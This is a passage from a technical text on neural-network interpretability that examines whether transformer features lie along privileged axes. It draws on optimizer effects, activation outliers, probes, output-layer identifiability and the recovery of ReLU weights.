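*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an idealised case that shows why. A vector has one very large entry and Gaussian noise everywhere else. With 1,280 entries, an outlier of 30 and noise of variance one, its kurtosis is about 220. A suitable rotation spreads the outlier evenly, so that every coordinate receives 30/√1,280, or 0.84. Adding the same number to every entry doesn't affect kurtosis, so it falls to 3, the kurtosis of the Gaussian noise. The vector keeps its length and its component of size 30 in one direction, but that direction no longer lies along an axis.

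### Why training singles out the axes

Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error as explanations for the outliers. LayerNorm's mean subtraction and gains depend on the axes, but outliers were just as common in the model with single-gain RMSNorm, and the tails were, if anything, heavier. Rounding error was a candidate because it might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates.

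To test the rounding explanation during training, two more models were trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation at every read and write, and the other used a different rotation each time. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. In the model with the shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared when the vectors were rotated into the axes the layers compute in. In the model with different rotations, only slight tails appeared there, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, and they become large only when the layers share those axes.

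That pointed to the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by a multiple of the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. If a writing matrix becomes *RW*, its gradient *G* becomes *RG*, and the step rotates with it. A model that starts out rotated therefore stays a rotated copy throughout training. Adam, the optimizer that most language models have used, divides each entry of its step by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so its step depends on the axes. On Adam's first step, for example, a gradient of (3, 1) leads to a step in proportion to (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), and Adam's step is in proportion to (1, −1). The original step is (1.41, 0) in those axes, which is a different direction.

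Elhage and colleagues concluded only provisionally that Adam was responsible, since some other mechanism might be involved. Kaul and colleagues tested this directly on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They compared Adam with SGD, with RMSProp (which keeps Adam's division by typical size but drops its averaging of past gradients), and with their own OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's calculation to the rotated gradient, and rotates the resulting step back. Some runs also changed the softmax, the function that makes each token's attention weights sum to one. With the standard softmax, an attention head must assign its full weight even when no token is relevant, and most of it usually goes to the first token. The modified version lets the total fall below one. Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better.

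| Optimizer | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, one gain | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
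| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, gain per coordinate | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The comparison of Adam with OrthoAdam is the most informative, because the SGD runs took eight times as many steps. Changing only the axes in which Adam does its division reduced the kurtosis from 140 to 3, with almost no increase in perplexity.

The last three rows show that Adam doesn't fully explain the outliers. Per-coordinate gains brought them back, which makes sense because these gains also depend on the axes. The result with the ordinary softmax is harder to explain. In separate, longer runs at the same size, OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 for later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 for the first token. With a single gain, nothing in the model's forward computation favours one coordinate of the stream over another, so it isn't clear what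 tied the first token's outliers to particular coordinates.

Adam is also no longer universal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pre-trained with a newer optimizer, Muon. In its idealised form, Muon takes the singular value decomposition *U*Σ*V*ᵀ of the gradient matrix and steps along *UV*ᵀ. Rotating the gradient to *RG* turns the step into *RUV*ᵀ, so the Muon update has no preferred axes in the stream. But *ARO* points out that developers commonly use Adam-style updates for the embedding and output matrices. The embedding matrix writes directly to the stream and the output matrix reads directly from it, so a Muon-trained model may still have privileged axes, though probably weaker ones.

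A larger model gives some support to the optimizer explanation. Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using an optimizer chosen to avoid privileged bases, and the model didn't develop the usual outliers (cited in McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*).

### Why the values are large at all

An optimizer that favours the stored axes can explain why a large component lies along an axis, but not why a network would have such a component at all. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that these outliers are useful because they let the network scale down the other components.

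The mechanism works through RMSNorm. Take a vector of 1,280 entries, each of size 1, so that the RMS is 1. Changing one entry to 100 raises the RMS to 2.97, and normalisation then shrinks the other entries to 0.34 and the outlier to 33.7. The gain for the outlier's coordinate can then remove it. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that this gain had fallen as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1. A gain of 0.004 reduces 33.7 to 0.13, so the outlier rescales the rest of the vector but contributes almost nothing itself to the next layer's input.

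Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. The ordinary model had a largest activation of about 6,000 and a final loss of 1.964. Cutting off values above 100 made training diverge, and cutting off values above 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. When they added learned gates that could do the rescaling directly, one in the attention layers and one after each normalisation, the largest activation fell to 430 and the loss to 1.951. They still used Adam as the optimizer. They don't explain why the network needs this rescaling.

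These results are compatible with the argument that Adam is responsible. A component of the same size in any direction would raise the RMS just as much, so the rescaling does not require the outlier to lie along a coordinate axis. But per-coordinate gains can remove the outlier afterwards most easily if it lies in a single coordinate. This may be why such gains brought back the outliers in the OrthoAdam runs. It can't be the only reason, since the models that Elhage and colleagues trained had heavy tails with a single gain.

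Changing the normalisation can also prevent the largest values. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a second normalisation after each layer suppressed them, as did Dynamic Tanh, which replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. The first token still received unusually high attention in these models. The size of the outliers is a poor guide to how much the axes matter, because Dynamic Tanh makes the axes matter more to the computation than RMSNorm does but produces smaller outliers.

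Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, traced large activations in image models to the largest singular values of the weight matrices. In layer 5 of three increasingly heavily trained models, the three largest singular components accounted for 14%, 89% and 95% of the largest activation. The pattern was much less regular in layers 1 and 9. *S2D* measured the MLP layers, where the axes matter anyway, and the models differed in more than the amount of training. Rotating the stream leaves singular values unchanged, so this account, too, concerns the size of the outliers and doesn't explain why they line up with the stream's axes.

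### Which coordinates become outliers

Which coordinates become outliers depends on the random seed. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, a public language model, that differed only in their seed. At the token with the largest activations, the three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run they followed over time, the final top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of that token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%.

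McClendon and colleagues also measured what keeps these coordinates large. Weight decay steadily shrinks all weights during training. For the large coordinates' weights, the gradient's push against this shrinkage was about a hundred times weaker than the decay. After Adam divided the gradient by its typical size, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. The researchers could not find what decides which of the early large coordinates survive.

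The effect of these values on training seems not to depend on the coordinates. In a smaller model with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues set the large coordinates to zero one at a time and measured the gradient that reached the token. Whichever coordinate they removed, including the largest, the gradient was inversely proportional to the RMS of the token's whole vector, which rotation does not change. Removing the largest coordinate changed the RMS by only about 5%.

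### What kurtosis can't decide

High kurtosis shows that training has favoured the stored axes. Training could also have favoured them if the kurtosis is 3, because the feature strengths could themselves be Gaussian, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Neither result settles whether claim B is true.

Randomly rotating the trained model's residual stream reduces the kurtosis of its activations from far above 3 to about 3. Any dictionary for these activations rotates with them, so the evidence about feature directions stays the same.

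The argument that predicts a kurtosis of 3 assumes that every feature has a definite direction and that these directions are random relative to the axes. A stream built from 5,000 sparse features with random directions would therefore have a kurtosis of about 3, as would a stream of pure Gaussian noise. A researcher could look for the feature directions in the first stream, but noise with the same variance in every direction has no such structure.

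The outlier coordinates don't provide a dictionary of features either. There are only a few of them, and Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were outliers whatever the input. They suspect that these coordinates don't represent any meaningful property of the text. A feature direction is useful because its strength changes with the input.

Kurtosis can provide information about feature directions if it is instead measured across many inputs, using the weighted sum along a single direction. For a feature that is on for one input in a hundred and off for the rest, the kurtosis along its direction is 98 if nothing else contributes to the sum. For Gaussian noise, it is 3 along every direction. A rotation moves the feature's direction but doesn't change the kurtosis along it. In superposition, other features add to the same weighted sum and generally bring its kurtosis closer to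 3.

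## Linear readers: probes and the output layer

A weighted sum is the simplest thing a later step can compute from an activation *x*. Several such sums form a vector *y* = *Ax*, where each row of the matrix *A* holds the weights for one sum. As in a transformer without normalisation, replacing *x* with *Mx* for any invertible matrix *M* leaves *y* unchanged if *A* is replaced with *AM*⁻¹. For example, the weights (1, 1) applied to the activation (3, 1) give 4. Doubling the first coordinate and halving its weight still gives 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 1 = 4.

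Linear readings therefore don't determine lengths or angles. In a transformer, those constraints come from normalisation.

If *y* = *Ax* only feeds another linear map *B*, the rows of *A* are arbitrary too, because (*BN*⁻¹)(*NA*) = *BA* for any invertible *N*. Attention layers contain such a pair, the value matrix and the output matrix, with only a weighted average over token positions between them. Mixing the rows of the value matrix and undoing the mixing in the output matrix leaves the layer's output unchanged, so no single row picks out a meaningful direction.

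The product *BA* determines which directions have no effect on the result. It also responds more strongly to some directions than to others, but these differences can single out at most *d* perpendicular directions, so they cannot identify an overcomplete dictionary. The response to *u* + *v* is always the sum of the responses to *u* and *v*, so the product does not distinguish *u* and *v* as the components from *u* + *v* as the mixture.

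### What a successful probe establishes

A linear probe is a weighted sum, usually with a bias, that a researcher fits to activations to predict a property of the input. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a simple probe separated true statements from false ones across many topics. Such a result shows that the property can be read linearly, but not that the network treats the property's direction differently from any other.

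Suppose one probe, *w*₁, reads the strength of "French" exactly, and another, *w*₂, reads the strength of "past tense" exactly. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ reads the sum of the two strengths, and *w*₁ − *w*₂ reads the difference. The researcher chose the labels, and someone who had labelled the same texts with the sum and the difference would have found equally good probes. This also holds for approximate probes, because if each original reading is off by at most ε, the sum and the difference are each off by at most 2ε.

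A probe's weights need not point along the direction that represents the feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Under linear representation, the activation *x* is a sum of vectors *a*ᵢ, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Under linear accessibility, each feature has a probe vector *b*ᵢ whose dot product with the activation, *b*ᵢ·*x*, is close to the feature's strength.

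Their illustration uses the features "cat" and "happy". With numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy, which are 53 degrees apart. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) for cat and (0, 1.25) for happy then read each feature without interference from the other, because each probe vector is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. Adding the happy representation vector to an activation raises the happy reading by 1 and doesn't change the cat reading. Adding the happy probe vector raises the happy reading by 1.56 but lowers the cat reading by 0.94.

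A linear change of the space turns *a*ᵢ into *Ma*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ into *M*⁻ᵀ*b*ᵢ, where *M*⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. For a rotation, *M* and *M*⁻ᵀ are equal, so both kinds of vector turn together. Other changes can move the two kinds apart or closer together. If *M* has the two probe vectors as its rows, both cat vectors become (1, 0) and both happy vectors become (0, 1). This puts the features 90 degrees apart and leaves every linear reading unchanged.

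Representation vectors and probe vectors can differ far more than this. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular vectors, then add one large common component to all the representation vectors and a different one to all the probe vectors. If the common components are three times as long as the original vectors, any two features' representation vectors are only about 26 degrees apart, while each feature's representation vector is about 84 degrees from its own probe vector. All readings stay accurate if the space has enough dimensions. But if all the vectors must have length one, accurate readings require each feature's probe vector to nearly coincide with its representation vector. The distinction matters for SAEs, whose encoder weights act as probes and whose decoder weights act as representation vectors.

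### How many features a layer can hold

Garg and colleagues also asked how many dimensions *d* a layer needs to store *m* features when at most *k* are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and each must be read to within ε. If any decoding method is allowed, a classical result from compressed sensing gives *d* = O(*k* log(*m*/*k*)) as sufficient, meaning some constant times that quantity. If each reading must be a weighted sum, they proved that

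*d* = O(*k*² log *m*) is sufficient, and *d* = Ω((*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*)) is necessary,

where Ω means at least some constant times the quantity, and both constants depend on ε. The lower bound requires ε to be larger than √5 *k*^(3/2)/√*m*. In words, the required width grows almost with the square of the number of active features but only with the logarithm of the number of stored features. This agrees with the near-square growth that Shi and colleagues report.

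The proof of the upper bound uses random vectors with entries ±1/√*d* as both representation and probe vectors. With enough dimensions, every overlap between different vectors is below ε/*k*, so *k* active features add less than ε of error in total. For a million features, ten of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, the formula in the proof gives about 22,700 dimensions for a random set to have at least an even chance of working. Doubling the number of stored features adds about 1,100 dimensions, while doubling the number of active features quadruples the total.

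The lower bound comes from the *m* × *m* table of every probe's response to every feature. The table must have values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, but its rank can't exceed *d*. An earlier theorem by Alon implies that such a low-rank table has some large off-diagonal entries. Garg and colleagues applied the theorem to many subsets of the features at once and concluded that if *d* is too small, some probe gives false responses of the same sign to *k* other features, and these add up to more than ε when all *k* are active.

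When features are either on or off, the lower bound still holds if a bias and an activation function such as the ReLU are added. An increasing function never reverses order, so it can't separate inputs whose weighted sums are in the wrong order. Thresholds can still affect which directions a network singles out, but they don't help a layer store more features when each feature has its own unit.

These bounds concern how large a dictionary the layer has room for and don't determine which one it holds. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text, independent of any model, so the list of features is given in advance. Applying *M* to the representation vectors and *M*⁻ᵀ to the probe vectors also gives another arrangement with the same readings.

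### The output layer

The output layer differs from a probe in that the vocabulary names each of its directions. It stores an unembedding vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y* and computes the score *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*), where *f*(*x*) is the final normalised state for the text *x*. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the next-token probabilities. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, or about 65 vectors per dimension, so its unembedding vectors form an overcomplete set of directions that anyone can read from the weights.

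Suppose the state becomes *Mf*(*x*) and every token vector becomes *M*⁻ᵀ*g*(*y*) + *c*, with the same *c* for all tokens. The new score is

(*Mf*(*x*))·(*M*⁻ᵀ*g*(*y*) + *c*) = *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) + (*Mf*(*x*))·*c*.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total, and the probabilities don't change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the same invariance for any invertible matrix and any constant vector. A suitable *c* can point any single token vector in any direction, so the probabilities constrain only the differences between token vectors.

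Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a converse. Suppose two models of the same width *d* give identical probabilities. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference of their token vectors multiplied by the state, so this product is the same in both models. Take *d* pairs of tokens and put their difference vectors into the columns of *L* for one model and *L*′ for the other. Then *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*) = *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*), and if both matrices are invertible,

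*f*′(*x*) = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ*f*(*x*).

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on the text, so one linear map relates the states for every text. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that the matrices be invertible the diversity condition. It can hold only if there are at least *d* + 1 tokens, which is 769 for GPT-2 small, and that model's vocabulary is far larger.

If the states also span the whole space, one linear map relates the token differences in the two models too. The probabilities therefore determine the token differences up to this map. For GPT-2 small, the map has 768² = 589,824 adjustable numbers, whereas the differences from a reference token contain 38.6 million. Claim B fails for these directions, because a rival set made by mixing them would assign the wrong probabilities to named tokens. But the theorem covers only directions that read out tokens, so it doesn't locate a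 direction for a feature such as "this text is in French".

Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on four released sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. Linear maps related the models' final states more closely than their states at three earlier layers. The theorem applies only loosely here, because the four models have different widths and don't give identical probabilities.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the requirements of equal width and diversity. Two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their states, and of their token differences, that contribute to the scores. The rest of the states can differ in any way, even nonlinearly. For example, if a model has three-dimensional states but all its token differences lie in one plane, the state's component perpendicular to that plane can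 be any function of the text.

This determines which linear properties every model with the same probabilities must share. For example, in some models, a linear probe on the state for a text alone can reproduce the yes-or-no probabilities that the model gives when the text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues proved that if this works in one model, it works in all models with the same probabilities, provided that the directions involved lie in the contributing part. These models also share parallel differences within the contributing part, because the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel there to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional in every context.

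Real models don't assign exactly equal probabilities, and some have different vocabularies. Marconato and colleagues also point out that plots of real models show parallel differences even when the vectors aren't restricted to the contributing part, although the theorem would allow large distortions in that case. They suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm constrains the states further.

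*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) presents this kind of theorem as only the first step towards finding features. The theorem identifies the underlying variables up to a linear map, which can mix them, so a further step has to use sparsity to separate them.

### Why angles need a chosen inner product

The ordinary dot product between two token differences changes under *M*, so the probabilities don't determine whether two such differences are perpendicular. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed a "causal inner product" to settle this. They consider pairs of concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it is male or female, and require the directions of such concepts to be perpendicular. With a further assumption, that these concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary, they arrive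 at a formula that replaces the dot product *g*·*h* with

*g*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*h*,

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. When *M* changes the space, *g* and *h* become *M*⁻ᵀ*g* and *M*⁻ᵀ*h*, and *C*⁻¹ becomes *MC*⁻¹*M*ᵀ. The *M*s cancel, so the new product has the same value in every linearly changed copy. Adding *c* to every token vector doesn't affect it either, because the covariance ignores a common shift and the differences cancel it.

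Another way to get this inner product is to transform the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, then change the states to match. In the transformed space, the vector used to read a concept and the vector used to steer the model toward it point the same way, as the cat and happy vectors did after the change above. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, the causal inner product puts probing and steering in one geometry.

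Other formulas would give equally invariant angles, though. For example, weighting each token by how often it occurs in text would give a different *C* and different angles. Choosing this formula therefore depends on the assumption about independent concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the proposal cautiously, as an attempt to define an inner product that captures meaning.

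*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that "features are directions" is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If only rotated copies of a representation count as the same, which is the appropriate standard for the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, ordinary angles are meaningful. If all states and token vectors that give the same probabilities count as the same, angles depend on the choice of inner product.

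### The output as a reference

The token vectors rotate with the stream, so they can serve as reference directions without relying on the stored axes. Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* uses them this way in 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. It passes what each layer writes through the final normalisation and the output matrix, then measures the angle between the resulting 50,257 scores and the model's final scores. A linear change of the normalised states, with the matching change of the token vectors, leaves both sets of scores the same, so the angle doesn't depend on an inner product in activation space.

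Attention layers wrote in directions 75 to 96 degrees from the final scores at every depth. MLP layers stayed near 85 degrees through most of the network and reached about 55 degrees at the end. If the token differences span the whole space, as the diversity condition requires, every direction changes some token's score relative to another's. The output layer can then be less sensitive to some directions than to others, but it can't discard any. Oskin describes the intermediate content as lying in directions that the output layer discards, which can't be literally true under this condition.

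Oskin also compared two models trained from different random seeds, after aligning them by their output layers. The two models' directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. Aligning the output layers fixes how one model as a whole is rotated relative to the other, so the remaining difference is between the networks and not between their coordinates. For these models, knowing the output directions was not enough to find the directions of intermediate concepts.

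*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* uses the vector of the model's predicted token as the single reference direction for each input. Across ten instruction-tuned models, this direction lay on average 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations varied most between prompts. This is less surprising given that two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular.

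The paper then removes the predicted token's direction and sorts the remaining directions by variance. Randomly rotating the activations within the few highest-variance directions at every generation step changed the output after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 for a random 12-dimensional subspace. But removing a direction that is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation barely changes those axes, and a random subspace contains little of the variance, so the experiment mostly shows that high-variance directions matter. A comparison of how tightly prompts cluster gives more support for using the predicted token's direction as a reference, since sorting by variance alone recovered only 46% to 80% of the pattern that appeared with the reference.

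Guda, the paper's author, cautions in a summary of the work that a token is predicted because it outscores its competitors, which is not evidence that the model stores the prediction along that token's vector. Also, in a model whose output matrix is separate from its embedding matrix, adding the same constant vector *c* to every token vector leaves the model's function unchanged but can change the predicted token's direction, and every angle measured from it, by any amount. The difference between the vectors of the predicted token and its closest competitor would be a safer reference, because *c* cancels.

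## The directions that neurons read

MLP neurons, like the output layer, single out particular directions, but they do so by means of a threshold. Neuron *i* takes the normalised stream vector *x* and computes

ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ),

then adds the result to the stream along an output vector *m*ᵢ. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the surface *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ = 0 and rises steadily on the other side, so the layer's function bends along that surface.

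In two dimensions, a neuron with weights (2, 1) and bias −4 bends along the line through (2, 0) and (0, 4). Rotating the stream and the weights together by 90 degrees counterclockwise changes the weights to (−1, 2) and leaves the bias unchanged. The neuron now bends along the line through (0, 2) and (−4, 0), the two original points rotated. Because this joint rotation preserves every weighted sum, the surface where a neuron bends always rotates with the activations.

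A transformer with a 768-dimensional stream typically has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, four per dimension. Their weight vectors form an overcomplete set, and nobody can trade them for mixtures as one can with the directions of linear probes. To see why, write the layer's output as

*F*(*x*) = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ) + *c*.

When *x* crosses the first neuron's surface, that neuron switches on and no other neuron switches on or off. The slope of *F* jumps by *m*₁*w*₁ᵀ, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of *w*₁. For the neuron with weights (2, 1) and a single output weight of 3, the slope jumps by (6, 3), which is parallel to (2, 1). Another layer with a neuron that reads *w*₁ + *w*₂ would bend where *F* is straight, unless another neuron with the same surface cancelled the bend.

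### Recovering weights from a function

A researcher with a copy of the model can look up every *w*ᵢ, but that doesn't settle whether a network with different weights could compute the same function while its neurons read different directions. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) answers this question for networks with one hidden ReLU layer of any width.

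Two changes never affect the function that a ReLU layer computes. One is renumbering the neurons. The other is multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output vector by the same number, because ReLU(3*z*) = 3 ReLU(*z*). Layers with redundant neurons allow further changes. A neuron whose output vector is zero can read any direction, and if the weights and biases of two neurons are positive multiples of each other, their combined contribution to the output can be split between them in any proportion.

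Beyond these, Ramakrishnan found only one further family of changes, which comes from the identity

ReLU(*z*) = *z* + ReLU(−*z*).

A neuron can therefore read the opposite direction if something else supplies the linear term *z*. In Ramakrishnan's example, the function

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2) + ReLU(−*x*₁ − 1) + ReLU(−*x*₂ − 1) − 6

is the same as

ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2) + ReLU(*x*₁ + 1) + ReLU(*x*₂ + 1) − 10.

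At the point (5, 0), for example, both give −3. All three neurons have reversed their directions, and the linear terms cancel because the three weighted sums always add up to −4. Reversing just one neuron would leave a term such as *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2 uncancelled.

A flip doesn't change the surface along which a neuron bends, so the function determines the direction the neuron reads up to sign. In a transformer, the sign is usually determined too, because the skip connection passes *x* on unchanged and has no adjustable weights that could absorb the extra term a flip creates. Ramakrishnan also proved that the weight settings with no freedom beyond neuron order and positive scale are dense, meaning that an arbitrarily small adjustment to any layer reaches one of them.

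Deeper networks are harder, because an observer sees only the combined effect of all the layers. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one output whose layers never get wider from the input onwards. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights, up to the order and positive scaling of its neurons, among almost all networks of the same shape. Their proof uses the surfaces in input space along which neurons fold the function. A first-layer neuron's surface is flat, while a later neuron's surface can bend where it crosses the folds of earlier layers, so the bends help identify which layer each fold belongs to. The theorem excludes layers wider than their input, as MLP layers are, and it proves only that some networks of each shape have this property.

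Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this geometry to infer a network's weights from its outputs alone. Their procedure tests inputs along long random lines, finds the points where the output's slope changes, and fits a flat surface around each. If the fold continues along that surface far from the point, it belongs to a first-layer neuron, and the surface gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. How much a second-layer neuron's surface bends at a first-layer fold then gives the weight between the two neurons. Combining these measurements determines the signs.

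Rolnick and Körding proved that the procedure works for all but a negligible set of networks, provided that neighbouring regions with different sets of active neurons have different linear functions and that the surfaces of any two connected neurons cross. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers very accurately, including networks trained on images of handwritten digits. In the second layer it missed a small share of the weights. No method can recover some of these, because if a second-layer neuron is off whenever a certain first-layer neuron is on, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output.

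Later work found more ways for deep networks to differ while computing the same function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which the function of each consecutive pair of layers determines the weights, but the function of the whole network does not. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two networks with the same function, one with a single hidden layer and one with two, so no renumbering, rescaling or flip within a layer can turn one into the other.

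These ambiguities matter most to someone who sees only the whole network's outputs. Interpretability researchers can feed any vector into a single MLP layer and observe its output, so Ramakrishnan's result applies to them. The inputs that occur in practice determine the weights less fully. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that input weights can change freely along directions that the input data never use. Normalisation restricts the inputs further. With plain RMS normalisation, every vector entering a 768-dimensional layer has length √768, or about 27.7. If a neuron's surface lies farther than that from the origin, the neuron is either linear on all these inputs or off on all of them.

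### Smooth activation functions

Many language models use smooth variants of the ReLU. GELU multiplies *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and SiLU multiplies *z* by 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). A GELU neuron curves upward only where its weighted sum plus bias lies between −1.41 and 1.41, so it has a band where the ReLU neuron has a sharp fold. The band turns with the stream, just as the fold does.

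The curvature still identifies directions. The second derivatives of one output form a matrix, and each neuron adds a multiple of *w*ᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ to it. The contributions of many neurons overlap at any one input, but the multiples change from input to input while the matrices *w*ᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ stay fixed. Comparing many inputs can therefore separate the neurons in principle.

Smooth activation functions differ from the ReLU in which weight changes preserve the network's output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that neurons can be reordered with any activation function, but rescaled only if the function scales with its input. Tanh does not, since tanh(2*z*) is not 2 tanh(*z*), so the length of *w*ᵢ is meaningful. The sign of *w*ᵢ is still arbitrary for tanh, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*) and reversing the output vector compensates exactly.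 For GELU and SiLU, the difference between the function's values at *z* and −*z* is *z*, so they allow the same flip as the ReLU, on the same condition.

| Activation | Order of neurons | Length of *w*ᵢ | Sign of *w*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | free | free | free if another term supplies *z* |
| tanh | free | fixed | free |
| GELU, SiLU | free | fixed | free if another term supplies *z* |

In a classical theorem, Sussmann (1992) proved that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons determines its weights, up to the order and signs of the neurons. Phuong and Lampert credit Fefferman and Markel (1994) with proving that the function of a deeper tanh network determines both its architecture and its weights, again up to order and sign.

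Models such as Llama use gated MLP layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies SiLU(*w*·*x*) by another weighted sum, *v*·*x*. Each unit therefore reads two directions, *w* and *v*, and only *w*·*x* passes through the SiLU.

### Why a neuron's direction need not be meaningful

Suppose a small network has to multiply two numbers, *p* and *q*. A ReLU layer can do this using the identity

*pq* = ((*p* + *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²)/4.

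For *s* between −2 and 2, ReLU(*s*) + ReLU(−*s*) + 2 ReLU(*s* − 1) + 2 ReLU(−*s* − 1) is close to *s*². Since *pq* = ((*p* + *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²)/4, four neurons reading *p* + *q* and four reading *p* − *q* give the product to within 1/16 when |*p*| + |*q*| ≤ 2. For *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the approximate squares are 2.5 and 0.5, and a quarter of their difference is 0.5, the exact product.

Each of the eight neurons reads *p* and *q* together. The neuron that computes ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1) switches on when *p* is 1.5 and *q* is 0, and also when *p* is 0 and *q* is 1.5. A researcher who varies one input at a time would call it polysemantic, but this isn't superposition, because there are only two quantities in a two-dimensional space. The folds support treating *p* + *q* and *p* − *q* as the layer's real features, but the case is weaker for the network as a whole, because any later layer that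 uses the product needs neither the sum nor the difference.

The task does not require these directions either. The same identity works with 2*p* + *q*/2 in place of *p* + *q*, and 2*p* − *q*/2 in place of *p* − *q*. These two directions are 28 degrees apart, while the original two are perpendicular, so no rotation turns one pair into the other. The output of a network built this way would bend in different places and have slightly different errors, so the recovery theorems could tell the two networks apart. The theorems determine which directions a given network reads, but not whether another network could do the same task with different directions.

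*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* defines the "monosemanticity assumption" as the idea that every variable a model represents has a single meaning in a good description of the model. It adds that "a single meaning" is imprecise. In the multiplication network, each neuron's output has a definite description, such as "the excess of *p* + *q* over 1". Whether that counts as one meaning depends on which quantities the person describing it started from.

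### Thresholds that many neurons apply together

In the pentagon network, each feature had its own threshold reader. A layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own reader, but it can still apply a threshold to every feature if each neuron contributes to several of them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Their layer computes something new from features in superposition, whereas the pentagon network only restores stored features.

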